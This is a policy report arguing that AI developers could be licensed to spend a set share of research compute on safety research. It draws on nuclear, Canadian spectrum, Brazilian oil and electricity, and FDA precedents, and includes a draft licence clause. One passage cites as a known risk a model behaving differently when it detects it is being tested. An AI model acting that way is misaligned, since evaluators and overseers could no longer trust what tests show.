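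It is unclear whether the nuclear rule would cover a research budget, since research on future designs is not obviously part of running an existing plant. AI companies would have good reason to ask Congress for wider protection. The easiest way to avoid the problem is to write any planned increases into the original licence, so that a later rise from 10% to 15% is not a new requirement.

### Renewal after 40 years

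A reactor's first licence lasts up to 40 years, and the owner can apply to renew it for up to 20 years at a time. Congress chose the 40-year limit mainly for financial and antitrust reasons, not because engineers expected reactors to wear out by then.

The safety review at renewal is narrow and concentrates on long-lived components with no moving parts, such as the reactor vessel, pipes and cables, because ordinary maintenance rules already cover pumps and other active equipment. The owner must also redo calculations that assumed a 40-year life, such as how brittle the steel vessel will become under neutron bombardment. If reviewers find a plant breaking a current rule, the NRC deals with the breach under the existing licence. The plant's other obligations generally carry over into the new term.

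This makes sense for a regulator that inspects plants throughout the term and can order changes at any time. It also keeps renewals quick. The NRC reviewed the 2026 renewals for the Hatch and Robinson plants in 12 months or less, according to Nuclear News' *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026). The agency has proposed lengthening renewal terms to 40 years. A reactor whose licence had already been renewed once for 20 years could then run for 100 years in total.

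An AI licence with this kind of renewal would give the regulator little chance to raise the required share of safety research. A company could show that its security systems still worked and keep the same 5% share for another term. In broadcast renewal, the regulator does review the station's past conduct, but that is different from reviewing whether the original duty was large enough.

Congress would therefore have to state that the safety research share is open to revision at each renewal, and exempt the revision from any limit on backfits. An AI licence would also need a much shorter term than a nuclear one, since even a five-year licence would cover several generations of models. Companies would object that they could not plan around a share that might jump every few years. A published range, such as 5% to 25%, would partly answer this objection.

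### Who pays for nuclear safety research?

When Congress created the NRC in 1974, it gave the agency its own research office, which lets it check safety claims without relying entirely on data from the companies it regulates. The office studies, for example, how fuel behaves in an accident and how materials age. The Department of Energy is responsible for promoting new reactor designs.

Licence holders cover most of the costs of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). By law, the agency must recover about 100% of its budget in fees, apart from certain excluded activities, according to Nuclear News' *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* gives the total budget for fiscal 2026 as $971.5 million, of which about $153 million is excluded, and the annual fee for each operating reactor as $5.554 million. A separate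 charge for spent fuel storage and decommissioning brings the annual fee to $5.879 million. Companies also pay $337 for each hour that NRC staff spend on their applications.

The annual operating fee would raise about $528 million from 95 reactors. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells electricity at $40 a megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, so the fee is less than 2% of its revenue. Only part of the fee pays for research, and the amount depends on the NRC's budget each year, not on a fixed percentage.

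The NRC is also giving up an outside check on how well it spends that money. Under a rule published on 17 November 2026, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards would no longer review the agency's reactor safety research every three years, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The Commission could still ask the committee for a particular study.

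The industry's main research pool is the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that works on all kinds of power generation. Utilities set it up in the early 1970s, when senators were considering a tax on electricity to pay for a federal research agency. After Three Mile Island, it opened a centre to analyse the accident and share the lessons with plant owners. Membership is voluntary, so a company could stop paying EPRI without breaching its reactor licence.

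Plant owners had unusually good reasons to pool their research. Most had local monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another, and state regulators commonly let them recover the cost from customers. After Three Mile Island, they also knew that an accident at one plant could damage the whole industry. An accident at one AI company could do the same to its industry, but AI companies compete for the same customers and often regard their research methods as trade secrets, so a pooled fund for AI safety research would probably need a legal duty to contribute.

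Nuclear law sometimes requires research, but it defines the duty by the safety questions that need to be resolved. Under section 50.35, a company can get a construction permit before it has proved that every safety feature works. It must identify the features that need more research and carry out a programme reasonably designed to resolve the open questions before construction is due to finish. The company can stop once it has resolved them, even if that takes only one test, but it has no right to operate the plant while they remain open, even after ten years of tests.

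This rule avoids arguments about what percentage is enough and rewards companies for finding answers quickly. It works less well for AI because developers and regulators do not yet agree on which experiments would show that a very capable model is safe. A percentage is cruder, but a regulator can require it before anyone can write the full list of questions.

Until 1970 the government licensed most commercial power reactors under a part of the Atomic Energy Act meant for research and development. It did so because the technology's commercial value was unproven, and this classification set no minimum research budget. Neither the standing licence conditions in section 50.54 nor the fee system sets a research share, though individual reactor licences can contain special conditions, and one of these may do so.

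### Conditions about waste, money and competition

Congress has attached other financial duties to reactor licences. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the NRC may not issue or renew a reactor licence unless the owner has a waste-disposal contract with the Department of Energy or is negotiating one in good faith. The contracts required owners to pay a tenth of a cent for every kilowatt-hour they sold. For the 1,000-megawatt reactor above, that came to about $7.9 million a year, or 2.5% of revenue.

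This payment is the nearest nuclear equivalent to a required share of safety research. It rose and fell with the plant's output, and the department could spend some of it on research into waste disposal, though the Act did not fix how much. Companies paid reliably because they could not get a licence without a contract.

Reactor owners paid the US Department of Energy to dispose of their waste, but the department, which was supposed to start collecting it in 1998, still has no permanent site for it. Courts have awarded the owners billions of dollars in damages, and the department cut the fee to zero in 2014 after losing a case in the D.C. Circuit. The licence condition raised money but could not make the programme succeed. The same could happen if AI companies paid for safety research that an outside body managed badly.

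Owners must also show that they will have enough money to decommission a plant, which means removing the radioactive material and making the site safe after closure. NRC rules set minimum amounts by reactor type and size, adjust them for rising costs, and require regular reports. Many owners build up the money in trust funds outside their control, so they can't spend it on something else in a bad year. An AI developer could place a year's safety compute with an outside cloud provider, which would make it harder to divert that compute to a product launch that had fallen behind.

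Some licences also carried antitrust conditions, which had even less to do with radiation. From 1970 the Atomic Energy Act required a review of whether a new commercial plant would strengthen a utility's monopoly. The resulting conditions required some large utilities to carry electricity for smaller competitors or offer them part-ownership of the reactor. Congress ended these reviews for new applications in 2005.

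The waste and antitrust duties show that a licence can carry conditions that do not make the licensed plant safer. But Congress explicitly authorised both conditions, so the NRC did not have to infer them from the "adequate protection" standard.

### Did licensing make nuclear power too expensive?

The main objection to copying nuclear regulation is that it helped stop the industry from building plants. In *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990), the physicist Bernard Cohen argued that tightening rules had quadrupled the cost of a plant, after allowing for inflation. New requirements often arrived during construction, so builders had to tear out finished work while interest accumulated on their loans. Industry leaders still make similar complaints. Joe Dominguez, who runs Constellation, the largest US operator of nuclear plants, said in 2025 that companies were "answering silly questions, not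 the important ones", according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) compared reactor construction costs in several countries and found that they rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which suggests that expensive reactors are not inevitable. US costs were already rising sharply for plants finished before Three Mile Island, so the orders that followed the accident can't explain the whole increase. Critics pointed out that the study used industry figures for South Korea and left out interest during construction.

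A 2020 study in the journal *Joule* by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the US cost increases. Indirect costs, such as engineering and supervising workers, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, which is meant to hold in radiation after an accident, more than doubled by 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. Some supervision exists because of regulation, so the study does not rule out the NRC as a cause, but it suggests that Cohen's explanation is too simple.

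Utilities had other reasons to stop building. Growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, borrowing became expensive, and companies cancelled many plants before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia received a combined licence in 2012 but still finished about seven years late, at more than twice their original cost. Regulation added some paperwork, and the NRC now concedes that some of the design changes it had to approve at Vogtle "may not have been important to safety", according to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. But the builders also started with an incomplete design, and their main contractor went bankrupt.

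The evidence supports a warning about unpredictable rules more than one about licensing in general. A company that knew its required share of safety research before setting its annual budget would not have to redo finished work to meet it. It could have to redo work if its licence let the regulator add new tests halfway through a training run.

### The rules since 2024

Congress and the president have both pushed the NRC to move faster. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required it to make licensing more efficient, and in January 2025 the NRC rewrote its mission statement to recognise its role in enabling nuclear technology. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the agency, in Executive Order 14300, to revise its regulations wholesale and decide on new reactor licences within 18 months.

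Several of the new rules are final. Part 53, a voluntary licensing route that relies more on calculations of risk, took effect on 29 April 2026, according to American Action Forum's *New NRC Nuclear Reactor Licensing Rule Overview and Implications* (2026). Contested hearings have tighter deadlines in cases announced from 3 December, and most renewals are on a 12-month schedule, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). In October the NRC also made it easier for companies to reuse safety data from reactors that the Energy and Defense departments had authorised.

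The largest change, still a proposal, is a 553-page draft the NRC published in July 2026. It would lengthen licence renewals, loosen siting rules and give companies more freedom to alter their plants without approval. It would also let some applicants for new reactors set aside less for decommissioning if they can justify a lower estimate, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The NRC estimates that the changes could save it and the industry up to $1.86 billion. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) listed 26 February 2027 as the planned date for the final version.

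A companion proposal would delete the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on numerical limits instead. NRC officials argue that this wording created open-ended and subjective expectations. An AI law that required "adequate" safety research would invite the same complaint, so one advantage of stating a percentage is that it is less open-ended.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the main proposal overall but has warned that the speed and breadth of the work could produce contradictions, and that removing detailed rules could create new weaknesses. The NRC is also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The agency says it still reviews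 every application independently and holds companies to the same legal requirements.

Executive Order 14300 can direct the NRC to rewrite its regulations, but it can't repeal the waste-contract requirement or the standard of adequate protection, because Congress put both in statutes. A required share of safety research would likewise be more secure in a statute than in an agency's rules.

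## Have licences ever required a minimum amount of research?

At least two countries have required companies to spend a minimum amount on research to be allowed to operate. From 1983 until May 2026, Canada required mobile phone companies to spend 2% of certain revenues on research as a condition of their radio licences. Brazil still requires research spending from oil producers and electricity companies. Calculating what a company owes under such a rule is easy, but showing that it did research it would otherwise have skipped is much harder. For medicines, the United States drug regulator orders particular studies instead of setting a percentage, and companies often finish those studies late.

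### Canada's 2% condition

Canada's industry ministry licenses the radio frequencies, or spectrum, that mobile networks need. The ministry, called Industry Canada until 2015, is now Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED). It first imposed the research condition in 1983 on a cellular licence for Cantel, now Rogers, according to Research Money's *Industry Canada reviewing R&D provision for wireless spectrum licence holders* (2009), and soon added it to most long-term spectrum licences.

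Under the standard condition in Industry Canada's *Guidelines for Compliance with the Radio Authorization Condition of Licence* (2014), a company had to invest at least 2% of its "adjusted gross revenues resulting from the use of this licence" in research and development related to telecommunications. These were service revenues minus payments to other carriers, bad debts, commissions and sales taxes. A carrier with C$5 billion of adjusted revenue had to invest at least C$100 million a year.

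The ministry took its definition of research from the Income Tax Act, which covers basic research, applied research and experimental development. Companies already knew this definition from claiming tax credits. The research could take place in any country. An AI regulator could borrow the same kind of definition to separate research from ordinary business, but tax law has no definition that separates safety research from other research.

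Carriers could largely choose when to spend the money, because the 2% was an average over the whole licence term. A company that earned C$100 million a year under a 20-year licence had to spend C$40 million on research in total, but the clause did not require it to spend any of that in the first 19 years. Strictly speaking, the ministry could not prove a shortfall until the term was nearly over.

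In February 2014 the ministry exempted any company from the research condition if it and its affiliates together earned less than C$1 billion a year from wireless services in Canada. Counting affiliates prevented large carriers from avoiding the condition by splitting into subsidiaries. Industry Canada (2014) explained that the condition could be a significant financial and administrative burden for small companies, whereas large ones had to invest heavily in research anyway to stay competitive. By that reasoning, the ministry exempted the companies whose behaviour the condition was most likely to change.

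Each carrier had to report its research spending within 120 days of the end of its financial year, in a statement signed by a company officer. In 2009 the statements had to be audited, according to Research Money, but under the 2014 guidelines the ministry only reserved the right to ask for an audit. According to Industry Canada's *Renewal Process for Cellular and Personal Communications Services (PCS) Spectrum Licences* (2011), the minister could revoke a licence if its holder broke a condition, and a breach also removed the company's "high expectation of renewal". The ministry might issue a short interim licence to a company that could soon correct the breach. The ministry's later decisions on the research condition mention no carrier that lost a licence for spending too little on research.

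### Did Canadian carriers do more research?

Research Money reported that by 2009 wireless companies had spent an estimated C$1 billion or more on research since the condition began, and that the three largest had exceeded 2% on average. The publication repeatedly asked the ministry for the figures and got no answer, so outsiders could not check how far above 2% each company was or what each had counted as research.

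The companies wanted the condition removed. Jim Patrick of the Canadian Wireless Telecommunications Association called it "a paper tiger" that produced paperwork and no research. *Canada Spectrum Licensing Best Practice* (2025), from GSMA, the international association of mobile operators, warned instead that compulsory research spending risked diverting capital. These complaints can hardly both be true of the same company. If a carrier would spend 3% on research anyway, a 2% minimum adds only paperwork. The minimum diverts capital only if the carrier would otherwise have spent less than 2%, and then it also increases research.

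The definition of research may explain part of the disagreement. According to ISED (2024), Bell told the ministry that the rules on eligible work were too narrow and did not count investments carriers were already making. A carrier could spend well over 2% on what it considered innovation and still have to look for projects that met the tax definition.

The best example of added research comes from Mark Goldberg, a telecommunications consultant who supported the condition. In the late 1980s Rogers met part of its duty by paying Ericsson Canada to develop network software. Goldberg credited this work with helping Ericsson's Montreal operation grow into one of the country's largest research laboratories, with more than 2,000 staff. But that growth took two decades, and Ericsson might have expanded in Montreal without the contract.

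The largest carriers asked again in 2017 for an end to the minimum (The Wire Report, *Telecoms call for 20-year term for AWS-1, no R&D minimum*, 2017). TELUS called the condition antiquated in a 2023 consultation, but ISED kept it in January 2024 and described research requirements as "integral" to the benefits that Canadians get from spectrum.

Two years later ISED reversed itself. Its *Consultation on Amendments to the Tower Siting Process* (2026) removed the research condition from every existing terrestrial licence on the day of publication. The minister could do this without Parliament because the duty was in the licences, not in a statute. The change followed a government-wide review of red tape. The Government of Canada (2026) announced the wider package on 19 May as a way to support 5G networks and speed up tower approvals, and did not mention the research condition.

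ISED's reason was that carriers' investment in "R&D related activities" already regularly exceeded 2%. That phrase may cover more than the research that counted under the licences, and the decision gave no figures for individual companies. Carriers were also subject to the condition at the time, so their spending doesn't show what they would have spent without it, but if it was well above 2%, the minimum probably had little effect. The ministry stopped requiring annual reports from the carriers at the same time, which will make it harder to find out whether research now falls.

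### Brazil's oil and electricity companies

Brazil puts its oil research duty in the contracts that companies sign with the state. These contracts work like licences, because a company can't produce oil without one. The National Petroleum, Natural Gas and Biofuels Agency (ANP) has included the research clause since its first contracts in 1998. Electricity companies have a similar duty under Law 9.991 of 2000.

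| Who owes the research | Minimum rate | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Oil companies with concession contracts | 1% | Gross revenue of high-output fields |
| Oil companies with production-sharing contracts | 1% | Annual revenue, at any level of output |
| Oil companies with transfer-of-rights contracts | 0.5% | Annual revenue, at any level of output |
| Electricity generators and transmission companies | 1% | Net operating revenue |
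| Electricity distributors | 0.75%, or 0.5% under a transitional rule | Net operating revenue |

The oil rates come from a guide by the industry's association, IBP (2022). Companies owe research money on a concession field only if it is productive enough to incur the "special participation", an extra levy on the most lucrative fields. This spares small fields without a separate exemption, since the government already has to work out which fields are subject to the levy.

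Brazil also controls who does the research, which Canada did not. ANP explains that under the older concession contracts, at least half of the money must go to projects at universities and other institutions it has accredited. The company may spend the rest in its own Brazilian laboratories, at affiliates or with Brazilian companies. Up to 30% of the institutions' half can go to Brazilian companies that work with them on an innovation project. Suppose a company owes R$100 million on a field with gross revenue of R$10 billion. It may spend R$50 million in-house. Of the other R$50 million, up to R$15 million can go to partner companies, and the institutions receive at least R$35 million. Later contracts split the money differently.

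The obligation has raised more than R$34.4 billion in total, according to Lopes, Silva Neto and Costa in *A Cláusula Compulsória de PD&I da ANP como Instrumento Estratégico*. Figures from the regulator's Raphael Moura, in *Cláusula que transforma* (2025), show that it came to R$1.1 billion in 2015 and R$4.2 billion in 2024. In between, it fell from R$2 billion in 2018 to R$1.5 billion in 2020, when oil prices collapsed, then nearly tripled to R$4.4 billion by 2022. A laboratory that depends on a share of revenue can expect its income to move with the company's sales, even when the research problems haven't changed.

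Some of this money probably paid for work that would have happened anyway. Petrobras, the state-controlled company that produces most of Brazil's oil, had its own research centre decades before the clause, and it could count existing projects towards the in-house half. Existing projects were harder to count towards the outside half. From 2006 Petrobras used much of that half to build university laboratories, which an oil company would have had less reason to pay for without the clause. By 2024 ANP counted 1,112 accredited research units, including 53 accredited that year. These figures suggest the clause at least moved research out of the companies. They don't show how much total research rose, because the regulator counts money, projects and laboratories and has no comparable group of companies without the duty.

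It is also unclear how useful the research has been. Moura reports that companies submitted 758 projects in 2024, of which 421 were applied research and only 37 basic research. Oil companies can use applied work soonest. In *Resultados de PD&I em Dados*, presented in 2026, Lima, the agency's research investment coordinator, said that the agency could now assess each project individually, but that its greatest challenge was learning from the whole portfolio. That is modest progress after more than 25 years. ANP (2025) has begun gathering evidence for a review of the current rule.

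The electricity law gives companies less control over the money. Of the amount due for research, 40% goes to a national science fund and 20% to the energy ministry for planning studies. The company spends the remaining 40% on projects under the electricity regulator's rules. A generator with R$10 billion of net revenue owes R$100 million, but chooses projects for only R$40 million. It has to pay the other R$60 million in cash, so it can't cover that part by relabelling existing work. Generators that use only wind, sunlight, biomass or small dams are exempt. Distributors owe a transitional rate of 0.5% for research, which Congress has repeatedly extended, and another 0.5% for energy efficiency.

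Research money that leaves the company is easier to check, but the government can also take it more easily. In 2021 Brazil's Congress diverted unspent research balances, and part of the new money until 2025, to hold down electricity bills. If an AI law collected safety money in a public fund, legislators would be tempted to do the same when the budget was tight.

### Drug studies with no percentage

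A pharmaceutical company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. The trials before approval are often too small or too short to reveal rare side effects, so since 2007 the FDA has been able to order further studies of serious risks once a medicine is approved. The agency sets the question and the timetable, and the company pays whatever the study costs.

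Many of these studies are still unfinished years after approval. In *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies*, Steven Woloshin and colleagues (2017) followed 614 studies that companies had to do, or had agreed to do, after approvals in 2009 and 2010. Five to six years later, companies had completed just over half of them and had not started a fifth of them. Some large trials need longer than that, so an unfinished study is not always late.

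Delay matters more when the FDA has approved a drug on early evidence, such as a change in a blood test, and is relying on a later trial to confirm that patients benefit. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services reported in 2022 that 104 of these accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials, and that about a third of them had at least one trial past its planned completion date. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. The confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the FDA didn't withdraw approval until 2023, after the company contested the withdrawal.

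Companies have an even weaker record on the studies in children that the Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 requires for many new drugs. Thomas Hwang and colleagues (2019) looked at 222 such studies, required after approvals between 2007 and 2014. Companies had completed 75 of them, or 34%, by the end of 2017.

The FDA can fine a company that misses an ordered safety study without good cause. The fines start at up to $250,000 and can reach $10 million if the violation continues. A drug with $5 billion of annual sales brings in more than $10 million a day. For the paediatric studies, Congress originally ruled out withdrawing approval, so that adults would not lose a useful medicine because of missing research on children. The FDA can publish a letter naming the company. As a reward, Congress allows six more months of protection from competitors for companies that complete paediatric studies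 at the FDA's request.

In 2022 Congress tried to reduce delays in confirmatory trials by letting the FDA require that a trial be under way before granting accelerated approval. A company is most willing to start a study while it is still waiting for permission to sell the drug. An AI regulator would have the same advantage if, before approving each large model, it checked that the developer had begun the required safety research.

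### When does a minimum add research?

A required percentage adds research only if it is higher than what the company would have spent anyway. Canada's 2% minimum may have been too low to add research at the large carriers. A 5% safety minimum based on research compute could also be too low at Anthropic, which estimated its share at about 6%.

A minimum can also lead companies that start above it to do less. Since 2014, India has required large companies to spend 2% of their average profits on social causes. In *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility*, Dhammika Dharmapala and Vikramaditya Khanna (2018) found that companies below 2% raised their spending, but large companies above 2% cut theirs. The Indian rule covers charity rather than research, but the incentive is similar. If the legal minimum were 10%, a developer that put 12% of its compute into safety might conclude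 that it was doing more than anyone expected.

The best measurement of relabelling comes from a Chinese tax rule. Companies that qualify as high-tech pay 15% corporate income tax instead of 25%. To qualify, they must, among other things, spend more than a fixed share of sales on research, such as 3% for large companies. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Zhao Chen and colleagues (2021) found that many companies reported just enough research to qualify. Some of the increase in reported research was real, but they estimated that relabelled expenses were about 24% of reported research. If an AI company reported a safety share of 10% and relabelled the same proportion, its true share would be about 7.6%.

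A study the regulator names is more likely to be one the company would not have done anyway, because a company rarely wants to pay for a trial that could end sales of a drug it is already selling. But the FDA's record shows that companies can take a long time to do these studies, and until they do, the order adds no research.

### Checking compliance and punishing a breach

When a rule requires a company to spend a set percentage on research, an accountant can check the total fairly quickly but can't easily say whether each project should count. Canada dealt with this by using a broad tax definition of research, and Brazil by sending much of the money to accredited outsiders. When a rule requires a specific study, the regulator can compare the finished report with the question it asked, so a company can't pass off unrelated work as the answer. But the regulator has to keep track of the studies.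 In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA lacked reliable data on the studies it had required, so it could not always tell which were overdue.

Requiring specific studies usually produces more useful research than requiring a minimum percentage, provided the regulator knows what to ask. The Makena trial took years, but it established that the drug did not work. A percentage requirement lets researchers pursue questions that no official has thought of, but it also lets a company choose the questions with the most commercial value, as the small number of basic research projects in Brazil suggests. An AI regulator could combine the two by ordering specific studies of known risks, such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and counting them towards a general minimum that also funds more exploratory work.

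A regulator can more easily set a proportionate penalty for missing a required spending percentage than for finishing a study late. If a carrier owed C$100 million and spent C$80 million, a regulator could order it to spend the remaining C$20 million with an outside institution. The Canadian clause did not include this step, so the ministry could only threaten the licence, which was much more drastic. When a drug study is late, the regulator has to estimate how much the delay harmed patients, or withdraw a drug that many of them still need.

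### How far this applies to AI developers

Mobile carriers and electricity companies have fairly steady, audited revenue. An AI developer may earn little while it is growing fastest, so a minimum set as a share of revenue would require little safety research during that period. Setting the minimum as a share of research compute avoids this problem, but research compute is not audited as revenue is.

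Fast growth also makes Canada's long averaging period much riskier. Suppose a developer's research spending doubles every year, from $1 billion in the first year of a licence to $16 billion in the fifth. An average safety share of 10% would be $3.1 billion of the $31 billion total. The company could do no safety research for four years and still comply by spending about 19% of its fifth-year research budget on it. By then it would have trained several generations of models without that research. A carrier with flat revenue that waited as long would have to spend 50% of its revenue in the fifth year, so it has a much stronger reason not to wait.

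The proposed AI shares would also be a heavier burden than the precedents. Under a 10% share, a developer with $15 billion of revenue and $9 billion of research spending would have to spend $900 million on safety research. This is 6% of its revenue, three times Canada's rate and six times Brazil's highest rate. Brazilian distributors can recover their research costs through regulated electricity prices, while an AI developer would have to absorb the cost or raise prices against competitors. Developers would therefore have more reason than the companies in the precedents to relabel other work as safety research.

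On the other hand, a safety share might add more research than Canada's condition did. Canadian carriers could count almost any telecommunications research, including work that improved their own networks, and they had good commercial reasons to do it. Safety research often benefits the public or a competitor more than the company that pays for it, so developers are more likely to do too little of it without a requirement. Brazil's experience suggests that outside researchers need time to expand before they can use new money. Its accredited laboratories grew over more than two decades. If an AI law demanded 25% in its first year, a shortage of qualified safety researchers would probably limit the work before a shortage of compute did.

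## How would a safety research share be written into a licence?

Which compute the law counts can matter more than the percentage it requires for safety research. For one developer, a 10% share could mean $100 million or $1 billion a year, depending on that choice. The clause must also set out what earns credit, how long a company may average its results, who checks the records and what happens if the company falls short. The statute must define qualifying safety research, because otherwise each company would write its own definition. The example condition below assumes such a definition. Its figures are illustrative, and a chip-hour is one hour's use of one chip.

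1. The licensee and its affiliates must use at least 10% of their research compute above an exempt amount for qualifying safety research. Each year the regulator sets the exempt amount at the number of chip-hours that $1 billion would rent.
2. Research compute means all chip-hours that go into developing AI models, whoever owns the chips. It includes final training runs, experiments, failed runs and AI agents that do research inside the company. It excludes serving customers, unless the company trains models on the results.
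3. Work that advances safety and capability equally earns no credit. Nor does routine monitoring of the company's models.
4. The licensee must reach 10% over each year and at least 7% in every quarter. It may carry a surplus into the next year, but not a shortfall.
5. Safety researchers must have the same access as other researchers to the licensee's newest chips and most capable models.
6. The licensee must log every workload and publish its totals each quarter. An auditor whom the regulator chooses must have access to the logs, code and staff.
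7. A licensee that falls short must give outside safety researchers the missing chip-hours, and half as many again, within six months. If it missed more than a tenth of what it owed, it may not start another training run above the compute threshold until it has done so.
8. The licence lasts two years. At renewal the regulator may set a new rate between 5% and 25%.

### Which compute should the percentage apply to?

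Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on compute: $1 billion on the final training runs that produce its models, $5 billion on experiments and $4 billion on serving customers. Before any exemption, a 10% share would be $100 million if based on final training, $600 million if based on all research compute (final training plus experiments), and $1 billion if based on all compute. The exempt amount in the clause would reduce the $600 million to $500 million.

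Compute figures for OpenAI and Anthropic allow a rough comparison. Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, and *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, in Tom's Hardware, gives figures from the prospectus for Anthropic's planned stock market listing.

| | Invented developer, one year | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
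| Final training runs | $1 billion | About $0.5 billion | Not disclosed |
| All research compute | $6 billion | About $5 billion | At least $5.9 billion, including internal use |
| Serving customers | $4 billion | About $1.8 billion | At most $3 billion, including free users |
| All compute | $10 billion | About $6.8 billion | $8.95 billion |
| 10% of final training | $0.1 billion | About $0.05 billion | Unknown |
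| 10% of research compute | $0.6 billion | About $0.5 billion | At least $0.59 billion |
| 10% of all compute | $1 billion | About $0.7 billion | $0.9 billion |

The OpenAI figures come from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year. They also leave out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has since committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. If 60% of that went to research, as at the invented developer, a 10% share of research compute would be $3 billion.

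Final training is the worst of the three bases, although compute thresholds rely on it. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put final runs at 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending. The figure was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. At OpenAI, a safety share set at 10% of final training compute would therefore have come to less than 1% of research compute.

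Requiring a share of all compute would make serving customers more expensive, because a company would have to add one chip-hour for safety for every nine it added for customers. If the share applied to research compute instead, only added capability research would require more safety compute. Gan's model supports taking the safety compute from capability research only at some companies. Taking it from research delays better models, while taking it from customers leaves them with less service now. If customers could use the freed chips as soon as capability research was complete, the delay would be a large loss. In his baseline, where capability research takes half of all compute, taking the compute from customers would then lose less. Taking it from capability research loses less once that research takes more than about 64% of compute. One frontier developer's accounts put at least 73% of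 its compute into uses other than serving paying customers, which matches Anthropic's prospectus, so the model supports taking that company's safety compute from research. At the invented developer, where research takes 60%, the model supports taking it from customers. A share of research compute would suit both companies, because each could still choose where to take the extra safety compute from.

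### Chip-hours, money or staff time

Money is an attractive measure because accountants already audit spending, but the result depends on accounting choices. Epoch AI reached its $5 billion figure for OpenAI by assuming that the company spread the cost of its research compute over two years. If OpenAI used three years instead, the 2024 total would be $6 billion and a 10% share would rise by $100 million, without any change in the research.

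A company could also report a higher safety share for the same work by assigning its most expensive chips to safety. Anthropic runs chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD as one shared pool, and Tom's Hardware reports that capacity it buys at short notice usually costs more. Epoch AI gives a range of $1.50 to $3 an hour for renting an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, so $300 million could buy anywhere from 100 million to 200 million chip-hours.

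Counting arithmetic operations would avoid relying on prices but would undercount experiments. Denain and Wu point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a long training run, because researchers wait between runs and fix failed jobs. If safety experiments used 10% of a chip's capacity and training used 30%, a safety team would need three chip-hours to earn the same credit as one chip-hour of training. Counting chip-hours would give both the same credit per hour. Because chips differ in speed, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes converting them all to a common unit such as the H100, so that an hour on a chip that does three times as much work as an H100 would count as three hours.

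Staff time would have been a reasonable measure when people did all the research, but now it can leave out most of a company's work. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026 (thezvi, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time (Soni, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from 1% in March. Leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Engadget, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028.

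Imagine a company with 900 capability researchers and 100 safety researchers. If each capability researcher supervises 30 AI agents and each safety researcher supervises three, the company has 27,000 agents on capability and 300 on safety. Its safety share is 10% by staff but about 1% by agents. A law requiring 10% of staff time to go to safety would count the company as compliant.

People still matter, though. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, on an outside review that concluded AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. If the same is true of safety research, a company that gave a tenth of its chips to AI agents under two supervisors would probably learn little. The regulator could ask for staff numbers as well as chip-hours, and treat a low staff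 count as a warning sign but not as a failure of the test.

### What earns credit?

OpenAI said in August 2026 that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring like this counted towards the required share, a company might reach 10% without doing any research. Monitoring is valuable, but it catches bad behaviour in existing models, while research looks for ways to prevent it in later ones. Excluding monitoring from the share would give companies some reason to do less of it, so the licence should require adequate monitoring separately.

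Work that improves both safety and capability is harder to classify. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to customers. Dean and Larsen would classify any workload that improves capability as capability research, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic used a looser rule for its own estimate, counting work as capability if it advanced both equally. The clause above uses Anthropic's rule. A stricter rule would prevent more abuse but could deny credit for much of the work that makes deployed models safer.

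A company could report its safety chip-hours accurately and still leave its safety team with old chips, spare capacity at night and last year's models. The clause therefore requires equal access. Such a rule would have helped OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had people and a public pledge but reportedly could not get the chips it asked for.

### Present safety shares and the choice of rate

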